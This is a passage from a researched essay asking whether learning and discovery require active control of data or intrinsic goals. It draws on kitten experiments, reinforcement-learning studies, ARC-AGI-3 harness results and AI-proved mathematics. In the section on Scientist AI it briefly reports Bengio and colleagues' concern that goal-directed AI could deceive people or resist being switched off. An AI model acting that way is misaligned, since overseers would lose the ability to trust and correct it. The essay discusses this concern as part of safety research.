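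The theorem concerns what the data contains, regardless of who collected it. This matters for an argument in the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell's book *Free Agents* (2023). Mitchell says that the only way to know whether X causes Y is to prevent X and see if Y still happens, and he concludes that general intelligence will not arise in systems that "only passively receive data". His premise is too strong, as the car shows, but close to the truth for many questions. His conclusion still does not follow, because a learner can read about an intervention that somebody else made.

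Mitchell also suggests that animals may be driven to find general causal principles because they cannot train on millions of examples or spend a long time computing what to do. If so, a learner with unlimited data might never need to look for such principles, which is a reason to test models on unfamiliar problems. But the pressure he describes comes from having little data, and engineers can limit a model's data without giving it any control over them.

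### The kittens in the carousel

Richard Held and Alan Hein ran the best-known experiment on control over data in 1963. They kept kittens in the dark except for three hours a day, when they put pairs of kittens in a lighted carousel. One kitten walked, and its movements pulled the other round in a basket. Both saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten controlled what they saw. Psychologists call such a pair yoked.

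Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a surface directly under one half and an apparent drop under the other. Only the active kittens distinguished the two sides. Held and Hein concluded that animals have to move themselves to develop visual skills.

In 1970, Hein, Held and a colleague tested whether the passive kittens might have become afraid to move or stopped responding to what they saw. They used kittens that had one eye open while they walked and the other open while they were carried. These kittens avoided the drop when using the eye they had walked with, but not when using the other. A general reluctance to move would have affected their behaviour with either eye.

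Other researchers had trouble repeating the original result. In 1988 Walk and colleagues suggested that a kitten in a basket learns little because it pays little attention. They showed some kittens that could not walk toy cars racing round a track. Others could drive a small cart forward by lifting their heads to press a switch. Both groups learned to tell the deep side from the shallow one, while kittens with similar exposure to light but nothing to hold their attention did not. Attention could also explain the result with one eye at a time, since each eye was open in different sessions and a kitten may have paid less attention when it was carried.

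Held's experiments with people had a similar history. He asked volunteers to wear prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. Those who walked around learned to compensate, but those pushed in a wheelchair by an experimenter did not. In 1964 he and Mikaelian let volunteers steer the wheelchair themselves, and they still did not adapt. Control over what they saw was therefore not enough, and practice at walking, the skill the prisms had disturbed, seemed to be what mattered. Several other laboratories found no difference between active and passive movement, and some found adaptation with no movement at all. By the late 1970s most researchers in the field thought that moving oneself helped people adapt but was not essential.

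These experiments support the necessity claim less than their fame suggests. The passive kittens had all the goals of a living organism, including staying alive, and were as self-producing as the active ones, so a lack of intrinsic goals cannot explain any failure on their part. The kittens with the toy cars also had no control over what they saw, except by choosing where to look. But looking is itself a kind of action, so the results do not show what an animal would learn if it could not direct its attention at all.

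### Two programs and one stream of data

Computer scientists can match two learners much more closely than psychologists can match two kittens. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, based their method on the carousel and called it tandem learning, after the tandem bicycle, on which only the front rider steers.

Their programs played Atari video games. Each used a neural network to estimate how much reward it could expect from then on for each available action. The active program usually took the action with the highest estimate and occasionally took a random one. Both networks had the same design and trained on the same moves and rewards in the same order, but started from different random weights. The researchers let the passive program play only to measure how good it was.

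In tests on 57 games, the passive program generally failed to learn from data that its active twin learned from successfully. After 100 million moves, the two networks rated different actions as best in, on average, more than three-quarters of the situations the active program met. Yet they gave similar estimates for the actions that the active program typically took.

Suppose, for example, that in some position moving left is worth 10 points and moving right is worth 2. The active program has learned to go left, so the data contain almost nothing about going right. The passive program has to extrapolate, and it happens to estimate that going right is worth 12. Nothing in the data corrects this, so when the passive program plays, it goes right. If the active program had made the same mistake, it would have gone right, scored 2 and lowered its estimate.

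Ostrovski and colleagues checked this explanation against an alternative, that errors grow through bootstrapping. Networks of this kind learn partly from their own earlier estimates, so a small error can grow. But when they gave the passive network the active network's estimates to learn from, the gap shrank only a little. More training on the same data made the passive network worse. Making the active network take more random actions helped, as this gave the passive network more evidence about moves that looked bad.

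In a harsher version, the researchers copied a trained network, stopped training the original and let it keep playing. They then trained the copy on the original's games. The copy played well at first but soon played badly in all except the easiest games. This happened even when they trained it to predict the scores the original actually went on to get, without bootstrapping from estimated scores.

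The second program did much better when the researchers let it play too, so that 10–20% of its training data came from its own games. The gap disappeared when half the data did.

This is good evidence that control over data can do more than produce a good record. The record that was enough for one learner was not enough for an identical one, because each learner needs evidence about the mistakes it is inclined to make. But the passive program had the same goal as its twin, since it trained on the same rewards, and it learned roughly what the recorded moves were worth. It failed at playing because good play depends on being right about moves that the record hardly covered.

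A broader record can partly make up for the lack of control. The networks learned from the active program's most recent million moves. Agarwal and colleagues had earlier got strong results by training programs passively on a full record of about 200 million moves, which included many more bad moves. When Ostrovski and colleagues gave the passive program a longer record, it declined more slowly but usually still ended up well behind the active one. They conjectured that this kind of learning is unstable on almost any fixed set of data, and that learning to act generally requires some interaction.

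### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

The tandem programs had to master a particular game from a record of another player playing it. A learner might instead acquire a general method for finding things out and use it on something new. Lampinen and colleagues asked whether an agent could learn to be a scientist by reading a textbook about earlier experiments.

The researchers built simple systems of five variables, A to E, and changed which variables affected which in each round. An expert program set each variable in turn to test how the others responded. The researchers then gave it the goal of making one variable as large as possible, and it determined which variable to change. The learner was a small neural network trained only on recordings of the expert, to predict its next action.

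D did not influence E, even indirectly, in any of the recordings. In the hardest test, changing D was the best way to increase E. The learner now carried out its own experiments, discovered this influence and obtained close to the highest possible reward. Simple rules, such as repeating whichever experiment had produced the highest value of E or relying on correlations, could also have earned some reward. But the learner's choices matched the expert's much better than they matched any of these rules.

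In another version, a cue showed which five of ten variables mattered, and the expert experimented on only those five. When the learner was given combinations it had never seen, it quickly learned to test each of the five that mattered once and leave the others alone.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights, trained only to predict text. They described a game in which objects differed in colour, shape and texture. One of these properties secretly mattered, and the player earned a reward for picking up an object that was unique in that property. Before the final choice, the player could change an object's properties and see whether picking it up then earned a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which the property that mattered was always one of the same two. The model could then solve games in which the third property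 mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

Explanations helped the smaller networks too. In one experiment, the rewarded object in every training example was unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the examples could not show which property mattered. Networks that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose by shape, and those given explanations mentioning texture chose by texture. The causal hierarchy theorem does not rule this out, because the explanations supplied information that the examples lacked.

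The experiments used only small systems that had no feedback loops and allowed few possible experiments, and the researchers selected examples for the language model's prompt that worked well on the two familiar properties. The learners also had to intervene in each new system, and a follow-up test confirmed that watching it was not enough. A learner can therefore passively learn how to experiment, but finding out how a new system works still requires experimenting on it.

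Lampinen and colleagues cite evidence that active learning can be much more efficient than passive learning in people, animals and machines, and they expect models with some interactive training to develop more reliable strategies. Their result is compatible with active learning being better, but it is harder to reconcile with the claim that a learner needs a goal during training. The networks learned only to predict what an expert would do, and afterwards they pursued goals in situations that the expert had never faced. A defender of the claim could reply that the expert's goals made this possible, but those were not the learner's own goals.

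### Minecraft from recordings

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, tried passive learning on a much larger scale. Their program, Dreamer 4, learned to play the video game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of play that human contractors recorded, without playing the real game during training.

Dreamer 4 first learned a world model from recordings of Minecraft play, by predicting video frames from earlier frames and the player's mouse movements and key presses. The researchers then trained it to imitate the recorded players and to estimate when a task had earned a reward. Finally, it practised inside its world model, choosing actions, predicting their results and adjusting its choices to increase the predicted reward. This practice could make better use of what the recordings contained, but it could not add new facts about Minecraft.

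The hardest task was to find a diamond, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes and some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The player has to gather wood, make tools and use each tool to get the material for a better one. In 1,000 test games of an hour each, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time, made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found diamonds 0.7% of the time. An agent built on Gemma 3, a Google model already trained on a large amount of text and images, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. OpenAI's earlier VPT, which had trained on 270,000 hours of YouTube video, mostly got no further than making sticks.

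Seven diamonds are not many, but they are much more progress than one would expect if learning to act required interaction. One likely reason the result differs from that of the Atari experiment is that Dreamer 4 could try out its mistakes in the world model. If it overestimated the value of an action, trying that action in the predicted game could reveal the error, provided the world model predicted the result correctly. The researchers also trained it to stay fairly close to the behaviour in the recordings.

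An earlier version of Dreamer learned by playing. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), every copy trained on Minecraft found diamonds within 100 million steps, with no human data. At 20 steps a second, the rate in the contractors' recordings, that is almost 1,400 hours of play. Active learning thus seems to have needed somewhat less experience, and that experience came from the program's own clumsy play instead of skilled human play. But finding a diamond at some point in training is a different measure from the share of test games in which a program finds one, so the figures show only roughly how much less experience it needed. Even this version relied mostly on learning to predict what it would see, and less on learning from reward.

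The recordings pose the same problem as the two lights. Contractors who placed a few blocks in a row were usually building something, so the first blocks predict a finished wall without causing it. A human tester played inside several world models. In Oasis, an earlier model, placing a few blocks made large structures appear that the player had not built. The tester completed only 5 of 16 tasks in the larger version of Oasis, compared with 14 in Dreamer 4. So a passive learner can confuse what players intend with what their actions do, but a better model trained on the same kind of recordings largely avoided this. Dreamer 4's world model also has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, which limits how well it tracks things that are out of sight.

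Hafner and colleagues then trained the model on all the video but only 100 hours of the players' recorded actions. On two measures of how accurately it predicted the effects of actions, the model gained 85% and 100% of the improvement that the full set of actions provided. With 10 hours, it gained 53% and 75%. In another test, the model learned about two unusual regions of the game, one full of lava, only from video without actions. It still predicted the effects of actions there fairly well, having learned about actions in other regions. Most of what it learned about the game therefore came from video, and it needed relatively few recorded actions to connect this to the controls.

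### A robot that mostly watched

Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes, LeCun and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to the physical world. The researchers trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each video and had the network predict an abstract description of what was missing, instead of every pixel. They then kept this network fixed and trained a second one to predict how a scene changes when a robot arm moves, using less than 62 hours of recordings of arms that people had operated by remote control. The recordings included failures, and the researchers gave the network no information about tasks or rewards.

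A person shows the system a picture of the desired result. The system predicts the outcomes of many possible movements and carries out the one whose predicted outcome looks most like the picture. Then it looks again and repeats the process. The researchers tested it on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten attempts at each task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a robot model that learned to imitate recorded movements.

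| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The researchers gave the system help that these figures don't show. For the last two tasks, they also supplied pictures of the intermediate stages, which may be why the arm was better at picking up and placing a cup than at just grasping one. They tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. Octo had learned from far more robot data, but also passively, so the comparison shows only which kind of passive learning works better, not how either compares with a robot that practises. Still, the system can do a limited range of tasks with unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar rooms,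 even though it chose none of its data.

The 62 hours of robot data may matter more than their number suggests, because internet videos do not show what a command to a robot's motors will do. The system needed records of such commands to use what it had learned from the videos. However, people chose the commands, so the network needed data on the consequences of actions but did not have to act itself.

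### A child's camera and other people's hands

A single child's experience is much narrower than internet video, which comes from thousands of people. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong and colleagues used 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on its head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covered about 1% of the child's waking time. They trained a neural network to match the images with the words people said nearby. When they named an object and showed the network four pictures, it chose the right one about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

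Much like the kitten in the basket, the network had no control over its data, which depended on another learner's movements. The child turned towards interesting things and held them close, and its parents probably often named whatever it was looking at. The network still learned the meanings of a range of common nouns, although it may have benefited from the child's choices. Researchers could measure any benefit by training the same network on video from cameras fixed to the walls of the same rooms. If it did worse, that would show that a child's movements produce good data for learning words, but not that the learner itself has to move.

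Evidence also comes from people who have never been able to perform certain actions. Some psychologists think we understand other people's actions by silently imitating them in our own motor system. If so, people born without arms should find it harder to understand what others do with theirs. Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza tested this in 2016 with people whose upper limbs had been missing or severely shortened from birth. In eight experiments, these people recognised, predicted and remembered arm and hand actions as well as other participants, though with some variation between individuals.

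They had presumably learned about reaching and grasping largely by watching, which counts against the view that people must be able to perform an action to perceive it accurately. But they had also spent their lives moving in other ways, choosing where to look and pursuing their own goals. For example, some people without arms learn to grasp with their feet, and this may have helped them understand what hands do.

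## What rewards and interaction add to a text-trained model

Reward training may take a pretrained language model from solving a hard mathematics problem once in fifty tries to solving it most of the time. The training may have taught the model something new, or made it more reliable at something it could already do. In the second case, the model acquired the knowledge through prediction, and the goal that engineers assigned only made that knowledge easier to use. To find out which happened, researchers give the base model (the model before reward training) many tries at each problem.

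### Counting successes over many tries

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds 2% of the time fails 100 times in a row with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13. Its pass@100 is therefore about 87%.

A model that does better than another when each gets one try at a problem can do worse when each gets 100. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each 2% of the time. After reward training, the model solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. With one try at each problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 2%, so the training has made the model far more useful. But with 100 tries, the trained model still solves only the first problem and averages 50%, while the base model averages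 87%.

A model given many tries is also more likely to get an answer right by luck. Researchers often use problems from AIME, an American competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program guessing at random would have about a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 tries. A high pass@k on such problems therefore means little unless someone checks how the model reached its answers.

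### Base models that overtake their trained versions

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their reward-trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The mathematics models had between 7 and 32 billion weights, and most of the trained versions were trained with rewards only for correct final answers. The reward-trained models did better with one try per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of tries. On one set of problems, the largest base model solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 tries. In a separate training run, the model's first-try success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems it solved within 256 tries fell.

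The researchers read the models' solutions to the hardest problems they had solved, to rule out lucky guesses. In a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had solved 25 of the hardest, and 24 of those had at least one properly reasoned solution. The trained model had also solved 25, of which 23 had at least one properly reasoned solution. Lucky guesses are less likely in programming, because a program has to pass every test, and the base models overtook the trained ones there too.

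Sound written reasoning is still imperfect evidence of how a model reached its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that rewarding a model only for correct answers does not ensure that its answers depend on its written reasoning.

The base model could solve nearly all the AIME problems that the trained model could. It also assigned a fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, although the researchers checked this on only two problems. They concluded that current reward training makes good reasoning more frequent without adding new kinds of reasoning.

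Distillation, in which a model learns to predict solutions written by a stronger model, gave a different result. A model with 7 billion weights, trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, solved more problems than its base model however many tries the two were given. This student model had no reward of its own, yet it gained abilities that its pretraining had not given it. Its teacher had been trained with rewards, so a defender of the necessity claim can argue that an assigned goal was still needed somewhere, though not in the student.

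### Whether longer training goes further

In 2025 researchers at Nvidia reported the opposite result with ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). They trained a small model for much longer than usual, on a wider range of tasks that included logic puzzles. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model never solved, however many tries the researchers allowed. It gained most where the starting model had been weakest. The starting model was not purely pretrained, because it had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Yue and colleagues had left open whether more reward training could eventually take a model beyond its base.

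A third method is to start with easier problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that this can take a model beyond what its base model can do. It might work because training needs correct answers to reinforce. In their controlled experiments, Yue and colleagues had the model write eight answers to each problem. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, eight answers include a correct one less than 1% of the time, so training almost never has one to reinforce. If practice on easier problems first raises the success rate to 5%, eight answers include a correct one about a third of the time, and the model can improve from there.

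Each round of training strengthens only what the model already does occasionally. But after many rounds the model may do things that the original would almost never have done, so both results could be right. AlphaZero, the extreme case, began by playing Go at random, with no human games to learn from, and became stronger than any person. Reward training can therefore create knowledge. How much it creates in a language model probably depends on how long the training lasts and how much pretraining has already covered.

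### A few decisive words

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, investigated which parts of a solution account for the improvement from reward training. Their base model, with 4 billion weights, solved 10.0% of AIME problems at the first try, and 19.3% after reward training. They then had the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the base model's. This replaced only about 4% of the tokens, but raised the base model's score to 18.4%, about nine-tenths of the improvement from reward training.

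All the mixed solutions began with "Alright", the first word of the trained model's usual opening. When the researchers made the base model start with this word and continue on its own, it solved 13.2% of the problems. Using the base model's most likely token wherever the two models disagreed, after the same opening, produced only 14.7%. So most of the later improvement came from the particular tokens the trained model chose. Power sampling, which shifts the base model's sampling further towards its likeliest solutions, gave no consistent improvement on AIME.

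In one example, the base model missed the overlap between two families of solutions, while the trained model and the mixture both checked for it. This suggests that the base model already has much of the mathematics and that reward training teaches it what to do next. With 256 tries, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, so the base model's more varied solutions were still useful.

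The 4% figure may understate the contribution of reward training. The mixed solutions averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 4% is roughly 250 tokens, enough to state the main idea of a proof. Each borrowed token also influences everything the base model writes after it. Knowing when to check for an overlap is also know-how. These experiments support a practical need for assigned goals, because a model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries is of little use unless someone can recognise the right answer. They are much weaker evidence that a model cannot acquire mathematical knowledge without a reward.

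### Games without instructions

Unlike mathematics problems, the games in ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the non-profit ARC Prize, come without a stated goal. The player chooses actions in an abstract scene, sees what changes, and has to work out both the rules and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* contrasts this with the two earlier versions, which measured "passive" reasoning about puzzles.

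According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the games require only the most basic prior knowledge, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished. Scores depend on both the number of levels completed and the number of actions used, so a player that works out the rules scores higher than one that tries everything in turn.

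Scores rose quickly after ARC Prize released the test in March 2026. The best frontier model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game.

With the standard harness, a model has to decide which notes to carry forward during a game. With the adapter harness, which uses features designed by OpenAI, the model also keeps its earlier reasoning, and the software condenses the history when it grows too long. The two best scores came from different reasoning settings, but the setting hardly affects the gap. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. At the lowest setting, "none", it still scored 96.7% with the adapter.

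The model had the same weights and the same goal in both cases, so goals can't explain the gap of more than 35 points. Astra could work out nearly all the games if it retained its earlier reasoning. OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and reported it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the official harness had been discarding that model's reasoning after every action, and the model scored only 7.8% with that setup.

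This makes the adapter seem closer to the conditions people played under. But ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should manage with the standard harness, and a common harness is the only fair way to compare models from different companies. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses.

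The evidence for later results is weaker. In *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, Strands Agents claims that score for Claude Opus 5 with the company's own harness, more than three times the model's official score. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with the adapter, and that Tufa Labs won the open competition with 72.56%, using software that anyone can run offline. Tufa Labs had won an earlier prize in June with a small open model that treated each game as a programming problem (ARC Prize, 2026). If these reports are accurate, ordinary software around a model can supply much of what the test requires.

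### What playing the games shows about goals

Astra learned the rules of each game by acting. It kept notes on where objects were and how they interacted, in a compact shorthand it made up as it went along. In another set-up that let it run code, it played a game resembling a maze with guards. It first wrote a program to find a way through, then added programs for fighting and for predicting the guards' patrols, and it also wrote one to compare its predictions with what happened. The model's weights stayed the same, but its notes and programs changed when its predictions failed. Sutton's objection that a language model cannot be surprised, because nothing in it changes, therefore does not fit this case well.

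With the adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. Astra's efficiency counts against the idea that a system must have something at stake to learn quickly from experience. However, Astra had already trained on far more data than any person could read, so its efficiency within a game does not show that it needed little data overall.

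Astra had to work out what each game was about without being told, which is part of what Jaeger and colleagues mean by relevance realisation. But the designers had decided what counted as winning, and ARC Prize had set Astra to play. Jaeger would say that Astra discovered somebody else's goal. He could add that the games are small worlds, and ARC Prize agrees that, unlike the real world, they have fixed mechanics and definite endings. The results are good evidence against the claim that learning an unfamiliar environment requires intrinsic goals, but weak evidence about whether a machine could decide for itself which problems are worth working on.

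Like the other leading models, Astra was trained with rewards, so its scores cannot show what prediction alone would achieve. The scores also do not show that a learner has to play a game itself to work out the rules. One could test this by giving a second model the complete record of Astra's moves in the early levels and seeing how well that model handles the later levels.

### New mathematics from AI systems

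Results that nobody had proved before are better evidence of discovery, because a model cannot have copied a proof that did not exist. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased model, on 372 groups of mathematical results. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the company had given the model thousands of questions.

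OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated the main argument of one, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant. Only one had a proof formally verified in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

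By the end of November, about 42% of the release's main results had proofs in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the rest to be correct or repairable, but thought some would contain errors, possibly serious ones. People also struggle to read the manuscripts. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who could not follow the paper on one of his favourite problems.

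Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. Without them, nobody can estimate the model's success rate. A low rate would not invalidate the correct proofs or necessarily prevent discovery, because a model that rarely succeeds on a single try can still have a high pass@k. If a model finds a valid proof in 2% of its tries, 100 tries will usually produce at least one, and the model is useful if Lean can recognise it. The same model would be much less useful if a researcher had to read all 100 attempts.

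In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a day later the organisations that maintain Lean and its main mathematical library certified both the proof and the statement of the problem. The statement needed checking because a valid proof of a wrongly stated theorem would not establish the hypothesis.

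According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge steered the work towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances beyond his command of the mathematics. By early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided whether to award the prize. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, said that nobody yet fully understood the proof.

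The table shows where the goals came from in these cases. It includes a solution OpenAI announced in September to part of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion.

| Result | Who chose the problem | Who steered the work | State of checking by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes solution | OpenAI | Disputed: two mathematicians say OpenAI used their ideas, which it denies | OpenAI reports 17 hours of formalising and checking |
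| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | OpenAI, though the model may have posed some problems | Largely the model | Three withdrawn and at least fourteen revised; about 42% of main results formalised |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge | Alpöge at first, then increasingly Claude | Certified by the Lean and Mathlib organisations |

For the second row, it is unclear who came up with some of the questions. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them, because they were very specific or went against what experts believed. They suggested that the model had posed these questions itself, and OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked. If the mathematicians are right, the model did part of what biologists say only organisms can do, which is to decide what the problem is. Jaeger could still reply that someone had asked the model to look for problems.

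The certified proof is strong evidence against the claim that a system without intrinsic goals cannot discover anything beyond what its sources had found. It is also difficult to reconcile with Roli and colleagues' view that mathematical insight is not algorithmic, unless Alpöge supplied all the insight, and he does not describe it that way. But these systems have almost certainly had extensive reward training, so their success does not show that a purely pretrained model could do the same.

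Mathematics is also a special case, because a theorem follows from its axioms. A system that knows the axioms has all the information it needs, and a program can check the result. But somebody has to measure the boiling point of a new compound, because it does not follow from anything a model has read.

### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Sutton argue in their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience" that learning from human data is approaching its limits in fields such as mathematics, programming and science, because the most valuable discoveries lie beyond what people already know. They predict that future agents will learn mainly from long streams of their own actions and observations. They expect rewards to come from measurable effects, such as a user's heart rate or the carbon dioxide level in the air, rather than from a person's opinion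 of the agent's plan, because someone judging a plan in advance may reject one that would have worked.

Silver and Sutton imagine training a model on the ideas of earlier periods. A model trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and one from 300 years ago might use Newton's mechanics. To get from spirits to mechanics, people had to form hypotheses, do experiments and see the results. Silver and Sutton also describe AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that learned from about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker.

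The historical example is a good argument that science needs new observations, but it does not show that whoever draws the conclusions must have made the observations, let alone had a goal. Kepler worked out his laws largely from Tycho Brahe's measurements. AlphaProof got most of its proofs from its own experience but began with human ones, so that example also supports both sides.

The agents Silver and Sutton propose would have assigned goals. A user could say "improve my fitness", and the system would turn this into a reward based on measurements. Their proposal gives a lot of support to the view that assigned goals are a practical need, because rewards would let a system go on learning after it had used up the available text, but no support to the view that knowledge requires self-production. Yue and colleagues similarly suggest in closing that reward training may add little at present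 because models rarely interact with an environment over many steps.

### Choosing what to think about

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, argues that finding new ideas requires choosing what to think about. A mathematician who is stuck can try a special case, look for a counterexample, return to something that seemed odd earlier or give up. Most possible trains of thought lead nowhere, so someone who followed them at random would make no progress. On this view, a good researcher has learned which thoughts are promising and pursues them because they seem promising. This is goal-directed behaviour applied to thoughts instead of objects.

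This argument is more persuasive than the claim that knowledge in general requires goals, because it concerns only discovery. It also fits the evidence from Zhang and colleagues, whose reward-trained model contributed mainly decisions about what to do next. Byrnes has nevertheless criticised the way Silver and Sutton's essay would supply such goals, because he thinks the rewards they suggest would produce agents that do not care about people.

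One objection is that the system that chooses what to try need not be the one that has the knowledge. Alpöge pointed Claude to an approach, and in the mixed solutions one model made the decisions while another wrote most of the text. The separation was incomplete in both cases, since Claude also chose its own steps and the model that made the decisions also knew mathematics. A second objection is that a pretrained model can learn what good researchers tend to try next by predicting their writing, much as Lampinen and colleagues' networks learned to experiment by predicting an expert's actions. However, published papers leave out most of the dead ends, so a model has fewer examples of how researchers choose what to try than of finished arguments.

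### Separating knowing from wanting

Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI in a 2025 paper as an alternative to superintelligent agents. They fear that a very capable system with goals could deceive people or resist being switched off. Scientist AI would have one part that proposes theories to explain the data and another that uses these theories to answer questions. It would not aim to please anyone or to change the world. It would treat a sentence in its training data as evidence that somebody wrote it, but not necessarily as evidence that the sentence is true.

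If D is the data and T is a theory, the system's probability for an answer a to a question q would be

$$P(a\mid q,D)=\sum_T P(T\mid D)\,P(a\mid q,T)$$

If the three theories about why lights X and Y usually match are equally likely, the probability that Y will be on after someone switches X on is (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.63. The system could also calculate that this experiment would provide about 0.125 bits of information about which theory is right, while watching the lights for longer would provide none. It can therefore identify a useful experiment without wanting to know the result, and a person can decide whether to do it.

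With three theories this is easy, but a scientific problem may allow more theories than any computer could list. Byrnes's argument applies to whatever procedure selects which ones to develop and which to abandon. If that procedure keeps searching for better explanations and changes course when it gets stuck, it is goal-directed in the ordinary sense. Bengio and colleagues can answer that its only aim would be accurate probabilities, and that its training would never reward it for the effects of its answers on the world. If the training worked as intended, the system would be much safer than an agent that pursues outcomes in the world, but it would still have a goal.

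If a person has to approve every step of its research, a Scientist AI may also be much slower than an agent that runs its own experiments. If engineers instead connect it to a laboratory and let it run whichever experiment it rates most informative, the combined system acts in order to learn, and its designers have given up part of the separation they wanted.

The recent mathematical results do not show whether Byrnes or Bengio is right, because the developers of the systems that produced them did not try to separate knowledge from goals. One could train two models on the same mathematics, one to find proofs for a reward and the other only to estimate which statements are true and which steps are likely to be useful. An ordinary search program that does no learning could then use the second model's estimates to look for proofs. If it found as many new theorems as the first model with the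 same computing power, discovery would need a goal somewhere in the system, but not in the part that has the knowledge.

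## Whether a learner must model itself

When a person turns their head to the left, everything in their view shifts to the right. A brain that didn't account for the head movement would wrongly learn that rooms often slide sideways. An animal that learns from its senses therefore has to separate the changes it causes from those that would have happened anyway. In their 2026 paper, Pezzulo and colleagues count this ability among the foundations of an animal's world model. The ability requires at least a simple self-model. If every learner needs a self-model before it can learn about anything else, language models learn in the wrong order, because they begin by predicting what people wrote.

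### How animals discount their own movements

The receptors in an eye cannot tell whether the eye or the scene has moved. The brain can, because it keeps a copy of the command it sends to the muscles. This copy, or a prediction of what the movement will feel like, goes to the sensory system, which weakens or cancels the input that the movement explains. If s is the change an animal senses and f(a) is the change it predicts from its own movement a, the part it should attribute to the outside world is

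$$e=s-f(a)$$

If a turn of the head should shift the image by 10 degrees but the image shifts by 12, something in the outside world probably accounts for the other 2 degrees. *A History of Corollary Discharge* calls a signal that subtracts predictable input in this way an efference copy. Corollary discharge is the broader term for any signal from the motor system that affects how the brain processes sensation. Pezzulo and colleagues suggest that these signals also contribute to people's sense of controlling their actions, and that faults in them may lead people to attribute their own actions to someone else.

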